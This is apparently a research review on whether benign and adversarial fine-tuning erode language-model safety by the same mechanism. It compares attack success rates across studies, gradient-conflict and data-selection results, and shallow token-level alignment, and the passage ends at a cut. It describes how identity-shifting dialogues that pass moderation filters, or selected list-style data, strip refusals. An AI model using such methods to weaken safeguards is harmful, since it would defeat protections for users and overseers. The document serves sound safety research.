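# Whether benign and adversarial fine-tuning erode language model safety by the same mechanism

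## What is being compared, and what would count as the same mechanism?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Its developers first train it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. After this stage, the model does not reliably refuse requests, and it will continue a request for malware much as it continues a request for a recipe. Developers then give it safety training, in which they show it examples of refusals, or reward it for answers that human raters prefer, until it turns down harmful requests and still helps with ordinary ones. Here, an "aligned model" is one that has gone through this safety training.

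Companies and researchers fine-tune most aligned models, which means training them further on data for a particular job, such as legal questions, code or customer dialogues. Afterwards, the model often begins to answer harmful requests that it used to refuse. This safety erosion can follow training on openly harmful material or on ordinary, seemingly harmless task data. It is still an open question whether the same thing goes wrong inside the model in both cases. The answer matters in practice because a fault that a short prompt can correct is a much smaller problem than one that requires a new round of safety training.

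Safety training seems to change a model's weights very little. In 2024, *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* found this for all three of the methods it tested on synthetic data. The change moves unsafe inputs towards the null space of certain weight matrices (the inputs that a matrix maps to zero), so that safe and unsafe requests form separate clusters. A change that small should be easy to disturb, but the finding is compatible with further training either reversing it or leaving it in place and overriding it.

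### Fine-tuning and its loss

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model requests together with the answers it should have given. Training then looks for the change in the weights, Δθ, that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here θ stands for the weights of the aligned model, sᵢ for the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation), uᵢ for the user's message and aᵢ for the answer to imitate. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the loss splits into one term per answer token. Each training step shifts the weights slightly to make the next token of the desired answer more likely.

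This loss formula is the same for cooking questions and harmful questions, and no term in it rewards the model for keeping its refusals. If two kinds of fine-tuning damage safety by different mechanisms, the difference must come from the data or from settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the data.

Full fine-tuning lets every weight change. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper alternative, low-rank adaptation. A layer that used to compute h = W₀x now computes

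h = W₀x + BAx

The original matrix W₀ (d by k) stays frozen. Training updates only B (d by r) and A (r by k), which together have far fewer parameters than W₀ because the rank r is much smaller than d or k. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, LoRA cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of up to 10,000.

LoRA also shows why claims that fine-tuning "removes" safety need some care. The original weights don't change, so subtracting BA recovers the aligned model exactly. Yet the network that runs, with BA added, may refuse nothing. We therefore have to ask whether safety remains in the network with BA added, because otherwise every LoRA model would count as having its safety intact, however it behaved.

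### How safety is scored

The usual test puts a fixed list of harmful requests to the model and counts how many it answers. That share is the attack success rate (ASR), and the name has stuck even for cases where nobody attacks anything. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, write it as

ASR(θ) = (1/|H|) Σ 1[Judge(response to x) = unsafe], summed over all requests x in H

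where H is the list of requests and the bracket counts 1 if a judge finds the response unsafe and 0 if it does not. The judge is usually another language model. Guo and colleagues take their requests from HEx-PHI, a benchmark that goes back to Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, who drew up thirty requests for each of eleven kinds of use that OpenAI's or Meta's policies prohibit, 330 in all.

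Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 grade every response from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Their main metric, the harmfulness rate, is the share of responses graded 5. This is a strict version of ASR because it excludes harmful responses that are only partly compliant. To check GPT-4's grades, four of the authors graded 400 responses themselves. Their agreement with GPT-4 was strong on whether a response was harmful (Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but only moderate on the exact five-point grade (0.54).

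An older and cheaper method searches the response for stock refusal phrases and counts anything without them as a successful attack. It can therefore count a model as unsafe for writing a responsible-gambling leaflet when asked for a gambling scam, and as safe for giving full attack instructions followed by a warning that they are illegal. The choice of test can greatly change the gap between harmful and benign fine-tuning, which matters if the size of that gap is used as evidence about the mechanism. When GPT-4 judged responses to Qi and colleagues' own benchmark, their Llama-2 model's harmfulness rate was about five times as high after training on harmful data as after training on Alpaca, a common instruction dataset (80.0% against 16.1%). With keyword search on AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful instructions, the rate was about eighteen times as high (95.6% against 5.2%).

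### The 2023 comparison

Those figures come from the experiment that set up this question. In October 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two aligned models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could access only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had released. Both models are now old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but the experiment's division of training data into three kinds is still used.

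The first kind is harmful fine-tuning, on harmful requests paired with answers that comply. Qi and colleagues used 10, 50 or 100 such pairs.

The second, identity-shifting fine-tuning, used ten handwritten dialogues with no harmful content. In some, the model declares itself an absolutely obedient agent, and in the others it carries out a harmless request in that role. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of the ten. These two kinds make up adversarial fine-tuning, since in both somebody designs the data to weaken refusals.

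The third kind, benign fine-tuning, uses ordinary task or instruction data with no harmful content and no such aim. Qi and colleagues used Alpaca and Dolly, two popular instruction sets, after filtering out examples related to safety. For Llama-2, they also used LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches a model to discuss images. Researchers disagree about how clearly defined the "benign" category is.

The table gives the harmfulness rate before and after each kind of training.

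| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 identity-shifting examples | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca (about 50,000 examples) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (about 15,000 examples) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (80,000 examples) | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

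Ten identity-shifting examples raised the harmfulness rate by 87.3 percentage points on GPT-3.5 Turbo, after ten passes over the data, and by 72.1 points on Llama-2, after five. Tens of thousands of Alpaca examples, in a single pass, raised it by 26.3 and 15.8 points respectively. The starting rates differ because each dataset had its own system prompt, which Qi and colleagues used in both training and testing. The identity-shifting models were therefore tested with a prompt that instructed them to be obedient. Before fine-tuning, the models refused everything under that prompt, so the prompt alone cannot explain the rise.

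Some results hint that the two routes differ. More passes over the identity-shifting data steadily raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses, from 7.3% after three passes to 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten. More passes over Alpaca lowered the rate slightly, from 31.8% after one to 23.0% after five. Qi and colleagues attribute this drop to overfitting, which probably made the model worse at answering any request, including harmful ones. Benign fine-tuning also weakened safety unevenly. The effect was largest for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning, in both models and with every benign dataset.

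The oddest contrast is in prefix tuning, which leaves the weights alone and trains only a short run of vectors placed ahead of the input. On Llama-2, Alpaca raised the harmfulness rate to 24.8% and harmful data raised it to 42.4%, but the identity-shifting examples had no effect, even though Qi and colleagues had searched for the best settings for the adversarial runs. With LoRA, all three kinds of data raised the rate. On its own, this is weak evidence that a new identity needs a deeper change than Alpaca's erosion does, because the identity-shifting set had only ten examples and Alpaca had fifty thousand.

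Later work makes it less clear that benign fine-tuning does less damage than harmful fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples, and ASR rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. This is close to the effect of 100 harmful examples on Llama-2, though the models and judges differed. With LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, the same 100 Alpaca examples left ASR at 2.4%, whereas in 2023 LoRA had increased Alpaca's effect on Llama-2. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a milder effect from fine-tuning on Dolly with LoRA, with one Llama-3.1 and two Qwen2.5 models scoring between 0.20 and 0.30 on StrongREJECT, a graded scale from 0 to 1. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) ran many attacks under one protocol and also found that purely benign samples can compromise safety,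 and that an attack's strength depends heavily on the model. Much of the variation may be due to the amount of fine-tuning and the settings used.

### Why equal scores settle little

Qi and colleagues suggested two possible explanations for why benign fine-tuning erodes safety. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. The other is a tension between being helpful and being harmless, in which training only on helpful answers makes the model favor helpfulness. Forgetting would mean the model has lost something it learned, while the second explanation would mean it still has what it learned but that learning is overridden. Both would raise the harmfulness rate, so that measure can't distinguish between them.

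Two fine-tuned models can have the same attack success rate for different reasons. If both answer 80% of harmful requests, one may no longer represent a request for malware differently from a request for a recipe, while the other may still represent the difference but start its answer with "Sure" anyway. In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) brought harmful and identity-shifting versions of Llama-2 to nearly the same harmfulness score, about 4.5 out of 5, and found clear differences between them inside the network.

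Different attack success rates (ASRs) don't show that the mechanisms differ, either. A model at 16% and a model at 80% may have undergone the same process to different degrees. A fair comparison therefore requires fine-tuning copies of one aligned model on different data until their ASRs match, and only then looking for differences, which few experiments have done.

### Suppression and removal

This report examines the hypothesis that benign fine-tuning mostly suppresses safety behaviour, while adversarial fine-tuning removes more of it. Suppression means that the structure the model learned in safety training is still present when the model runs but no longer determines its output. Removal means that this structure has degraded, so the model would have to learn it again. Guo and colleagues explicitly hold the first half of the hypothesis, arguing that benign training "does not primarily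 erase" the model's representations of safety but disturbs the late computation that turns them into a refusal.

Research on unlearning, which tries to make a model lose chosen knowledge, draws the same distinction. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) defines forgetting by how much relearning can restore. Let E be performance on the forgotten material, θ₀ the original model and θᵣ the model after relearning. Forgetting is reversible if E(θ₀) − E(θᵣ) is close to zero, and irreversible if a large gap persists. The same definition can be applied to refusals, but eventual recovery then proves very little, because enough safety training will teach almost any model to refuse, including one that never refused before. How much training recovery takes is more informative.

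*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which Lee and colleagues took a model that had once had a capability and matched its behaviour to that of a model that had never had it. The first model still recovered the capability faster, which is evidence that something had survived. For safety, the natural measure is the number of safety examples or training steps needed to restore refusals. If an eroded model needs about as many as a comparable control model that never had safety training, its safety was gone. Much of the structure behind refusals was still there if the eroded model needs far fewer, or if a prompt restores refusals without training.

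Even then, the two terms are the ends of a scale. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studied a small network in which training had silenced one feature. Restoring a single number from an earlier checkpoint brought part of the feature back in some versions, but had no effect in others, where the internal representation had been free to adapt. The study recommends measuring a signal's strength separately from how well it still discriminates. A refusal signal may be faint yet still stronger for every harmful request than for any harmless one, and measuring only its strength would make it look removed. The network was tiny, and the study does not claim that language models behave the same way.

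These definitions make the hypothesis testable by comparing two copies of one aligned model fine-tuned to the same ASR, one on benign data and the other on adversarial data. If the hypothesis is correct, the benign copy should regain more of its refusals through prompting, need fewer safety examples to regain the rest, and keep a clearer internal separation between harmful and harmless requests. It would count against the hypothesis if both copies recovered equally easily and separated the requests equally clearly. It would also count against the hypothesis if identity-shifting models recovered as easily as benign ones, because the difference would then depend on whether the data contained harmful content rather than on whether it was adversarial.

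### Same at which level?

"The same mechanism" is ambiguous even with all of this settled. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished between the problem a system solves, the representations and processes it uses, and the physical parts that carry them out. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies this scheme to AI. A slightly finer division is useful for safety erosion, and the hypothesis makes a prediction at each of its levels.

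- The training signal is the change in behaviour that the examples demand. Benign examples should put little direct pressure on refusal, because the model already answers requests of that sort, while adversarial examples should demand compliance outright, either with harmful requests or as a declared identity.
- In the weights, benign training should disturb safety as a by-product of learning something else, whereas adversarial training should run more directly against the change that safety training made.
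- Internal representations are the patterns of activation that a request sets off as it passes through the network, among them the refusal direction, whose strength governs whether the model refuses. Benign training should leave these patterns readable and weaken only their hold on the output; adversarial training should blur the patterns themselves.
- On output tokens, the prediction concerns token depth, meaning how far into a response the change reaches: benign training should mainly alter the opening words, and adversarial training should alter the continuation as well, so that the model complies even after a refusing start.
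- In behaviour, at equal ASR, a prompt or a handful of safety examples should bring a benignly trained model back, while an adversarially trained one should need more.

One of these predictions can hold while another fails. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Offset Learning* that harmful data and safety-degrading benign data can train the same shift from refusal to compliance on different inputs. That would be one mechanism at the level of the training signal, but the resulting weights or representations could still differ. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) shows that outputs and representations can also disagree, since information that models appear to have forgotten, judging by their outputs, can still be recovered from their internal representations.

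Examining a model's internals does not guarantee a unique answer either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several different circuits (subsets of a network's components) can reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit can support several interpretations. A researcher who finds different circuits in the benignly and adversarially fine-tuned models may therefore have only picked different ones from the many that reproduce the same behaviour. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a formal way round this problem. They count two interpretations as equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent. Their method estimates whether two models share an interpretation without first specifying it.

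A more direct test is to copy internal activations from one model into another and see how the output changes. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) used this method, called cross-model activation patching, to study how a model keeps track of which object has which property before and after fine-tuning. The original circuit was still present in all three fine-tuned models and did the same job. This is about as strong as evidence for a shared mechanism currently gets, but it covers only one task. Equivalent evidence for safety would show that activations can be swapped between a model eroded by benign fine-tuning and one eroded by adversarial fine-tuning without changing which requests either model refuses.

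Any such test also needs a baseline for how much models differ when the mechanism is the same. Two copies of a model fine-tuned on the same dataset in a different order end up with somewhat different weights, but that doesn't make them examples of two mechanisms. A difference between benignly and adversarially fine-tuned copies is evidence of different mechanisms only if it is clearly larger than the difference between two benign copies or between two adversarial ones.

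## Is there a clear line between benign and adversarial training data?

Comparing benign with adversarial fine-tuning requires deciding which datasets belong in each group. Researchers have sorted data by the trainer's intent, by the content of the examples, and by the effect of training on the model's refusals. These criteria give the same result in extreme cases, such as a saboteur who uploads a hundred answers to requests for malware, but they conflict for many of the datasets that researchers study.

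### Intent, content and effect

Many companies offer fine-tuning as a service, training a model on data that customers upload. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing defences, describes motives that range from accidental contamination of the data to deliberate attempts to break the model's safety rules. Hostile intent is a good reason to ban a customer, but it can't explain how fine-tuning erodes safety, because the same file changes the weights in the same way whoever uploads it. Intent affects the model only through the examples the customer chooses.

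Work on defences usually classifies training data by its content. *Antibody* (2026) defines a harmful sample as a harmful request paired with an answer that complies, whether the user included it deliberately or by accident. *Surgery* (2026) assumes that a share p of the samples in an upload are harmful, that the rest are ordinary, and that nobody can separate the two. On this view, "harmful" describes individual examples, so a dataset can be harmful to any degree.

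In practice, a moderation filter usually judges whether the content is benign. *TrojanPraise* (2026) calls its data benign because filters flag it about as rarely as ordinary data, while acknowledging that the examples are not harmless in meaning. Filters also disagree. The identity-shifting dialogues passed both of Qi and colleagues' checks in 2023, but when Wang and colleagues ran Llama Guard, Meta's content classifier, on their version of the data, it flagged 5.0% of the examples, compared with 0.6% of a cleaned copy of Alpaca.

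Other researchers classify data by its effect on safety. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists misalignment caused by benign data as a type of harmful fine-tuning attack. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, put a hundred harmless list-writing examples under "harmful tasks", next to a hundred openly harmful ones, because both did severe damage. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) scores individual examples by how much they degrade safety. Classifying by effect is useful to a company deciding what to keep out of its training runs, but it makes the comparison of mechanisms circular, because if everything that badly damages safety counts as adversarial, benign data does little damage by definition.

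The table shows how the criteria come apart.

| Training data | Trainer's intent | Content | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with compliant answers, from an attacker | hostile | harmful | severe |
| The same examples, left in a customer's data by accident | innocent | harmful | severe |
| Identity-shifting dialogues | hostile | harmless | severe in 2023, slight in some later tests |
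| Ordinary examples picked because they damage safety | hostile | harmless | often severe |
| Ordinary maths problems | innocent | harmless | slight to severe, depending on the training |

The usual definition of benign fine-tuning combines the first two criteria. Identity-shifting data and the data in the fourth row both fail only on intent. The fourth row is harder to classify because all its examples came from a dataset that researchers call benign.

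### Harmless examples that do unusual damage

The fourth row is from *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024), which fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on sets of 100 Alpaca examples. Random sets produced an attack success rate (ASR) of 13.0%. The 100 examples most similar to known harmful ones in the model's internal representations produced 71.0%, slightly more than the 65.8% from 100 openly harmful examples. One pass over all of Alpaca produced 34.6%. These figures are averages over five runs, and a response counted as a success only if GPT-3.5 gave it the highest harmfulness score. On Dolly, the most damaging selection produced 53.3%, compared with 8.2% for a random 100.

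The result also held for newer models. Fine-tuning on the same Alpaca selection brought Llama-3-8B to 57.0%, compared with 25.9% for random examples, and Gemma-7B to 49.3%, compared with 34.2%.

Most of the damaging examples were lists, bullet points or maths questions. When He and colleagues trained on a hundred Alpaca requests for lists, without any further selection, the attack success rate (ASR) was 39.4%. A hundred maths and conversion questions gave 56.3%. They also rewrote the answers in the random hundred as lists, which kept the topics the same but raised ASR from 13.0% to 55.5%. A content filter wouldn't flag an answer for being a numbered list, so it would miss whatever did the damage here.

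Ordinary data for a real task can also make a model less safe. After training on a hundred random problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the model complied with 41.0% of harmful requests, although this varied a lot between runs (a standard deviation of 17.5 points). When it was trained on the problems ranked least risky, it complied with only 19.4% and was about as accurate at maths, so some of the damage was unnecessary for learning the task.

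These examples may not simply be disguised harmful data, even though He and colleagues found them by their resemblance to it. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, got similar damage without using any harmful data for comparison. They looked for outliers, meaning examples that have an unusually large effect on the model's weights. The table gives the mean harmfulness of Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses, on the usual scale from 1 to 5, after training on a hundred examples of each kind.

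| Training data | Mean harmfulness |
|---|---|
| None | 1.18 |
| Random Alpaca examples | 1.13 |
| Random Dolly examples | 1.21 |
| Outlying Alpaca examples | 3.47 |
| Outlying Dolly examples | 3.71 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.55 |

Two common moderation tools flagged far fewer of the outliers than of the harmful examples. Guan and colleagues also found that ordinary examples with answers of fewer than four tokens were especially damaging. Models trained on them became noticeably worse at ordinary tasks and answered harmful requests in only a word or two, which limits the practical danger. The short training answers have little in common with harmful ones, which tend to be long and detailed, so resemblance to harmful data probably doesn't fully explain the damage.

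Hsiung and colleagues looked instead at the data from the original safety training. They safety-trained Llama-2 base models on refusals that were either similar or dissimilar to the later fine-tuning data, and then fine-tuned them. Safety was generally less durable when the two sets of data were similar. After fine-tuning on SAMSum, a set of chat summaries, the 13-billion-parameter model gave unsafe responses to 80.33% of harmful requests if its safety data had been similar and 70.00% if it had been dissimilar. Fine-tuning on openly harmful data showed the same pattern in models that had received less safety training, with 89.33% for similar safety data and 77.67% for dissimilar.

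One property of the safety data affects both kinds of fine-tuning, which is mild evidence for a shared weakness. The evidence is only mild because the two groups of models already differed before the later training. Averaged over the experiment's four tasks, they started at 16.67% and 10.33% in the first comparison, and at 30.00% and 24.67% in the second. Without added defences, the gap on the 7-billion-parameter model never exceeded 7.33 points, and it reversed slightly in one comparison on harmful data.

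A later version of *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* considers two explanations for why lists are so damaging. Either the format itself is the problem, or any set of very similar examples makes the model fit narrowly to that set and lose its earlier training. Fine-tuning on a hundred examples from a tight cluster in Alpaca produced 56.33% unsafe responses, compared with 40.67% for a selection like He and colleagues'. For Dolly, the figures were 68.67% and 52.33%. The paper takes these results as support for the second explanation. But the Alpaca cluster consisted of requests for lists, so its result fits both explanations. The experiment with rewritten answers can't distinguish them either, because putting a hundred answers into one format also makes them more alike.

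### Does the damage depend on conflicting gradients?

A common explanation for all of this is gradient conflict. The gradient of an example's loss, written ∇ℓ(z), gives the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Suppose one training step of size η on example z changes the weights from θ to θ′. The loss on some other example z′ then falls by approximately

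ℓ(z′; θ) − ℓ(z′; θ′) ≈ η ⟨∇ℓ(z), ∇ℓ(z′)⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is positive if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. If z is a packing list and z′ is a harmful answer, a positive value means learning to write the packing list makes the harmful answer slightly more likely. If z′ is a refusal, a negative value means the same training makes the refusal slightly less likely. In either case, the packing list conflicts with safety even though it contains nothing unsafe.

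The similarities that He and colleagues measured have the right signs for this explanation, but they are tiny. On a scale from −1 to 1, the similarity to harmful gradients was 0.05 for lists, 0.01 for GSM8K and about −0.04 for random examples. He and colleagues only conjecture that gradient similarity is the cause.

In September 2026, Guo and colleagues tested whether such conflict is necessary. They fine-tuned three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the hundred Alpaca examples with the least conflict, first using a score based on He and colleagues' work and then using Guan and colleagues' score. If conflict were the cause, these models should have kept most of their refusals.

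| Version of the model | Random 100 | Lowest 100, He and colleagues' score | Lowest 100, Guan and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

The attack success rate was above 52% in every case. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict affects how severely safety erodes, but that ordinary fine-tuning erodes it even without conflict. That would be important because it would mean benign data can erode safety without any special relationship to harmful data.

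However, the low-scoring examples may not have been free of conflict. As Guo et al. describe it, the first score measures only similarity to harmful examples. When He et al. earlier tried a one-sided score of this kind on Alpaca, the lowest-scoring examples gave an ASR of 53.1%, higher than the 46.6% from the highest-scoring ones. Once the score also took similarity to refusals into account, the lowest-scoring examples gave only 3.8%. Guo et al.'s figures of 52.7% to 54.6% are very close to 53.1%, though the models and judges differ. The second score measures how strongly an example changes the weights, but not whether the change makes refusal more or less likely. In one of the three comparisons, the examples it ranked lowest did more damage than random ones.

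So the experiment shows that neither score can be trusted to find safe examples in Alpaca, but it doesn't settle whether data with no conflict at all would preserve safety. Guo and colleagues' conclusion has some independent support, since even the Dolly examples ranked lowest by the better, two-sided score raised ASR from zero to 17.5%. Perhaps ordinary training causes moderate erosion regardless of conflict, and conflict accounts for the rest. Repeating the test on Llama-3.1 with the two-sided score would show whether the 52% floor is real.

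### The same change on different requests

Wang and colleagues (October 2026) suggest sorting training data by how it changes the model's behaviour. For each example, they compare the aligned model's behaviour before training with the behaviour in the target answer. An example that pairs a harmful request with a compliant answer teaches the model to answer a request it would have refused. So does an example that pairs an ordinary helpful answer with a harmless request the model wrongly refuses, perhaps because it sounds like a harmful one. On this argument, harmful data and the kind of benign data that erodes safety train the same change, from refusing to complying, on different requests.

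Training a model to answer harmless requests becomes dangerous if the model learns to refuse less in general, including when it gets harmful requests it never saw in training. Wang and colleagues argue that this happens only if the model initially refuses a large share of the training requests and those requests offer no surface shortcut, meaning a superficial feature that lets the model learn to answer them without changing how it refuses other requests.

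They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with harmless training sets that varied in how often the model initially refused the requests and in whether they contained a shortcut. The clearest comparison was between two sets with the same target answers, where the model initially refused 91% of requests in the set without a shortcut and 94% in the set with one. It failed to refuse 69% of AdvBench's harmful requests after training on the first set, but only 5% after training on the second. Across all nine sets, the initial refusal rate was barely correlated with the failure rate after training (a rank correlation of 0.10). Among the three sets without a shortcut, though, the failure rate rose from 11% to 32% to 69% as initial refusal rose from 33% to 43% to 91%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so only the large differences mean much.

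A second experiment kept the answers fixed and varied how often the model initially refused the requests. Mean harmfulness after training, on the five-point scale, was 1.07 when the initial refusal rate was 6%, 1.62 at 18%, 1.72 at 49% and 2.03 at 88%. Training on the original examples gave 1.00.

This is good evidence that harmless data can erode safety by training refusals away, but the evidence that harmful data works the same way is weaker. On Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues' main harmless dataset removed refusal phrases from 94% of responses to harmful requests, but the mean harmfulness of those responses was only 2.82, compared with 4.64 after openly harmful training. Many responses evidently neither refused nor gave much help. Both datasets may weaken refusal, with harmful data also teaching the model to give detailed harmful answers. Alternatively, the harmful data may have trained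 against refusal more often, because the model had initially refused 98% of the harmful requests and only 34% of the harmless ones.

Wang and colleagues also tried an important control, training on the same harmless requests with refusals as the target answers. If the direction of the change is what matters, this should leave safety intact. ASR did fall to zero, but the two resulting models refused far too much. On a separate set of 200 harmless requests, one refused all of them and the other, trained on more varied refusals, refused 66.5%, compared with 3.0% for the aligned model. A model that refuses nearly every request will have a low ASR whether or not its safety is intact, so Wang and colleagues count this control as unresolved.

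Their argument implies that training to reduce over-refusal, the tendency of aligned models to turn down harmless requests, could also erode safety. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces over-refusal to safety training, in which the model comes to associate refusing with harmless wording that occurs in harmful requests. The natural remedy is to train the model to answer harmless requests that it refuses. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, uses harmless prompts that look like attempts to get round a model's safety rules, which its 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time. Both the intent and the content are benign, but the training replaces refusals with answers, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments. It may be safer in practice because it keeps only prompts that the model already answered at least once in four attempts,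 so the required change is fairly small.

*Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) studied preference training, in which a model learns to favour one answer over another, and found that benign-looking preferences can make the model more willing to comply with harmful requests. It recommends that companies that screen uploaded training data check which behaviour the training rewards as well as whether the text is harmful.

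### Data that the model never refused

Wang and colleagues' argument works only for data that the model initially refuses, but the model does not refuse much of the data that erodes safety. The table gives their figures for how often the aligned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused each kind of training request and how harmful its responses to AdvBench were after fine-tuning.

| Training data | Refused before training | Mean harmfulness after training |
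|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 98.0% | 4.64 |
| Harmless but often refused | 34.2% | 2.82 |
| Identity-shifting | 8.0% | 1.00 |
| Alpaca examples selected by He and colleagues' method | 2.0% | 1.59 |
| Ordinary Alpaca | about 3% | 1.13 |

The argument holds up well within this experiment, because the datasets that the model rarely refused did little damage. But the data in each of the last three rows has done severe damage in other experiments. He and colleagues measured an ASR of 71.0% with the selected Alpaca examples, and the 2023 identity-shifting dialogues raised the harmfulness rate by more than 70 points. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, a hundred ordinary Alpaca examples took this same model to 75.4%. Part of the discrepancy for the identity-shifting data may come from the test, since the 2023 experiment also used the obedient identity's system prompt during testing.

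The rest is most likely due to how hard each group trained its models. Wang and colleagues used LoRA with a low rank and changed only two kinds of weight matrix, whereas He and colleagues and Guo and colleagues let every weight change. The erosion that Guo and colleagues saw in this model also disappeared when they switched to LoRA. But LoRA does not always prevent erosion. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on GSM8K substantially weakened the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than harmful data did. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found an ASR of only 3% after training Llama-3.2-3B on a thousand GSM8K problems. The erosion from Dolly in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* also came from LoRA, but with sixteen times the rank and five times the learning rate that Wang and colleagues used.

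Wang and colleagues' results make it unlikely that a few refused requests in the ordinary data caused all the damage in these cases. When their often-refused data made up a tenth of a thousand-example training set and the rest was ordinary, ASR ended at 11%. Most of the damage appeared only once that share exceeded 70%. Three refused requests in a hundred could hardly produce an ASR of 75% unless full fine-tuning is vastly more sensitive to them. Refusals are an even less plausible explanation for GSM8K, since an aligned model has no reason to refuse grade-school math problems.

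Training might instead remove a slight tendency to refuse ordinary requests, one too weak to ever produce a refusal, but Wang and colleagues' measurements count against this too. On 658 ordinary Alpaca requests, the aligned model gave "I", the first word of their standard refusal, an average log-probability of −11.6 as the first word of its answer. That corresponds to a probability of roughly 1 in 100,000, so there was very little tendency for training to remove.

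The argument could still hold in a broader form. Wang and colleagues define a behavioural transition as any change from what the model initially does to what the target answer does, and replacing a refusal with an answer is only the easiest case to observe. A model that normally opens with a friendly sentence also has to change if every target answer starts with "1." or consists of a single word. Guan and colleagues' outliers, which strongly affect the weights, may be examples that require large changes of this sort. But the broader claim is much less interesting, because harmful data would train the model to stop refusing, while lists, sums and one-word answers would train it to do something else and disrupt its refusals as a side effect. Both would lower the refusal rate, but showing that they do so by the same mechanism would require evidence from inside the model.

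Identity-shifting data complicates the comparison of benign with adversarial training. It shares its intent with openly harmful data, but it resembles lists and maths problems in that the model was already willing to answer nearly all of its requests before training. An experiment that pools harmful and identity-shifting data as "adversarial" could therefore average over two different processes. An experiment that compares only harmful data with Alpaca would test the effect of harmful content, but not of hostile intent.

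## Does the damage fall on the same output tokens?

Training on harmful answers and training on ordinary summaries teach a model different things, but both usually change how it starts its responses. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, which shares several authors with the 2023 comparison, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) reported that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its responses on the HEx-PHI benchmark with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response and leaves the rest much as it was. They call this shallow safety alignment, and suggest that it helps explain why both harmful and benign fine-tuning erode safety so quickly.

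If this is right, benign and adversarial fine-tuning affect the same weak point, at least in the output. The suppression hypothesis, however, predicts that only adversarial fine-tuning affects tokens much beyond the opening of a response.

### How blocking one token can block a whole answer

Qi and colleagues use three measurements, each taken separately at every position t in a response. The per-token loss is −log π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎), where π is the model's probability for the token yₜ, given the request x and the response so far. It is large when the model finds the training answer's next token unlikely. The gradient size is the length of that loss's gradient and measures how strongly the token pulls on the weights. The per-token KL divergence compares two models' probabilities for the next token:

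D(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero if the two models agree exactly and grows as they diverge.

Suppose a harmful answer is two tokens long. An unaligned base model gives the first token a probability of 0.9 and, once that token is in place, gives the second 0.95. The whole answer has a probability of 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. Safety training lowers the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged. The answer's probability falls to about 0.001, so the model looks safe, but it would still finish the answer 95% of the time if something got it past the first token.

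If refusing is the only alternative to that first token, the KL divergence between the aligned and base models is about 2.3 at the first position and zero at the second. When the aligned model is fine-tuned on this harmful answer, the loss starts at 6.9 for the first token and 0.05 for the second, so nearly all of it comes from the one token whose probability safety training changed. Raising that probability back to its base-model value undoes the safety training completely.

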